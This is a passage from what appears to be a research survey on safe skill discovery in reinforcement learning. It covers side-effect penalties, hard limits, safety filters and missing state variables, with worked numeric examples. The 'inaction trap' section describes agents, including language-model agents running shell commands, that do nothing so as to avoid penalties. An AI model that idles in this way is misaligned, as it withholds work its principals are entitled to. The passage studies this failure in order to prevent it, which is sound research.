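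Comparing a skill with the default policy in each circumstance can reveal harm that comparing their averages would miss. Suppose half of all roads are icy and the rest are dry. The default policy has a violation of 4 on icy roads and 0 on dry roads, while the skill has a violation of 2 on both. Their averages are equal, but the skill's violation is 2 higher on dry roads, which make up half of all roads, so its expected counterfactual harm is 1.

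Vaskov and colleagues tested the constraint on a simulated rover with uncertain road friction and a simulated tractor-trailer that had to park. It produced safer policies than earlier constraints did. They could rerun the simulation with the same random events, which is impossible on a real road. The measure also depends on the default policy, so with a poor one it would fail to count avoidable crashes as harm, much as a poor baseline distorts a side-effect penalty. The constraint has not been tested in skill discovery.

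### Temporary changes

The hard limits apply at every step, but the focused penalties for VIC and LSD miss any change that a skill reverses before it ends.

The best tested remedy is the focused version of DIAYN, which applies its penalty at every step, but this penalises ordinary movement heavily. Suppose a skill has 20 steps to fetch a tool from halfway across the map and return. With λ = 10, the penalties for the robot's own changing position add up to 50, while the skill can earn at most 55. It might work better to penalise temporary changes only for objects such as doors and cups, and to compare the robot's own position only at the end, but nobody has tested this.

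If a temporary change could injure someone, as forceful box pushing could, a hard limit is more appropriate. Kim and colleagues trained skills with a cap on contact force, but their safety critic only encouraged the skills to stay under that cap.

### Limits that make the task impossible

In MudWorld, the agent cannot reach the treasure under a "never muddy" limit. The tested remedy is to treat mud as a side effect instead. A hard limit of fewer than five muddy cells would match what the task already requires, but the agent could not guarantee meeting it. Every move has a 10% chance of going in a wrong direction, so a muddy agent could always end up crossing five clean cells before it reached the puddle.

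The plants in ForageWorld raise the same problem. The agent has four moves and no way to stand still, so over a long enough episode a run of slips could carry it onto a plant from anywhere. The safe region is therefore empty if the agent may never destroy a plant. Adding a "stay" action would make the region non-empty, but an agent that slipped into a cell next to a plant would have to stay there permanently, because any move might take it onto the plant.

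The combined problem can't be tested in these worlds without changing them. One option is to remove the random slips. Another is to accept a small probability of failure and use a shield that keeps a risk budget. Researchers have tested such shields on single actions but not on learned skills. For real robots, designers more often assume that disturbances stay below some known size and add a safety margin.

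### Moving from one skill to the next

Kim and colleagues' random sequences of skills are the best-tested remedy for unsafe transitions. In theory, a filter that runs throughout would work better. Ahmad and colleagues' driving results support this, although a designer specified what their skills were for.

A filter still doesn't ensure that the next skill can work as intended. If a car starts a gentle stop too close to a wall, the filter will brake fully to stop it in time, and the stop won't be gentle. Limiting the states where each skill may start would help. Ascari and colleagues' critic already estimates how likely a skill is to finish safely from each state, so a designer could allow a skill to start only where that estimate exceeds a threshold. This too is untested, and the threshold would have to be high because small risks add up over many skills.

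### Corrections that cause side effects

Full braking might also throw a cup off the seat. The usual filter replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one and takes no account of side effects. Suppose a robot could avoid a person by shifting its movement 0.1 units to the left, which breaks a vase, or 0.2 units to the right, which breaks nothing. The filter would choose left. A better rule for replacing an unsafe action a would be

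minimise ‖ã − a‖² + μ · (predicted side-effect cost of ã) over the actions ã in A(s)

With μ = 1 and a penalty of 1 for the vase, moving left scores 1.01 and moving right scores 0.04. The robot moves right because that score is lower. Both actions are safe, so the hard limit still holds. The rule is untested and requires a model that can predict the damage.

Corrections can also make skills indistinguishable. Suppose four of the 16 skills head for different places beyond a barrier, and the filter stops all four at the same spot. The best discriminator can then give each a probability of only a quarter, so the reward for each falls from 2.77 to 1.39. If the skills are still training, the lower reward pushes them towards different safe places, but if the designer adds the filter only after training, they will keep ending at the same spot. Training the skills with the filter from the start therefore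 seems better. The side-effect penalty would then also cover damage caused by corrections, and the skills could learn to avoid triggering the filter. Filters have worked this way for single tasks, but not yet for skill discovery.

### The inaction trap

If penalties are large enough, the best policy is to do nothing, a problem that *RLVP* named the "inaction trap". *RLVP* studied language-model agents that carry out tasks such as typing commands into a computer. Its remedy was to keep rewarding task completion, penalise specific forbidden actions, and give credit for required ones. Training also included a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour so that the agent could find it early. Penalising steps merely because they make no progress is a mistake, because the agent can avoid the penalty by taking no steps.

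In a test with a small language model and real shell commands, the penalty reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The agent did not become passive, since it took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of four. It completed only about 10% of the tasks, compared with 12% without the penalty, and that difference is within the variation between runs, so the test is better evidence about harm than about usefulness.

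Skill rewards offer some protection against inaction, because if all 16 skills stood still, the discriminator couldn't tell them apart and each would earn zero. But a VIC skill can gain at most 2.77 by acting, so it will still do nothing if the expected penalties are higher than that. Enforcing limits outside the reward helps, because the designer no longer needs a violation penalty of 15 or 154 and has only the side-effect weight to set. A filter can also cause inaction, as with the agent stuck beside a plant, so a test of the combination should report how often the robot stops making progress.

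### Variables missing from the state

Neither half of the combined objective protects anything the state leaves out. If the state has no variable for a vase, the focused penalty ignores the vase and the designer can't write a limit for it. Balogh's guarantees have the same weakness because they assume that the agent's description of a situation includes every distinction that matters. He constructed two worlds where this assumption fails, one with two simultaneous requests and one with a limited stock.

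Learning the variables from images is the most direct remedy, but so far it has worked only partially, on small grid games. Human feedback doesn't solve the problem, because a learned reward's input must also include the vase.

A designer could also add an attainable utility penalty computed from a compressed view of the whole scene, which needs no list of objects. Turner and colleagues used one to reduce side effects in SafeLife, with agents that learned a single task. Nobody has added it to a focused skill reward. Because the compressed view doesn't separate the variables, the penalty would also apply when a skill changes its own targets, so its weight would have to stay low.
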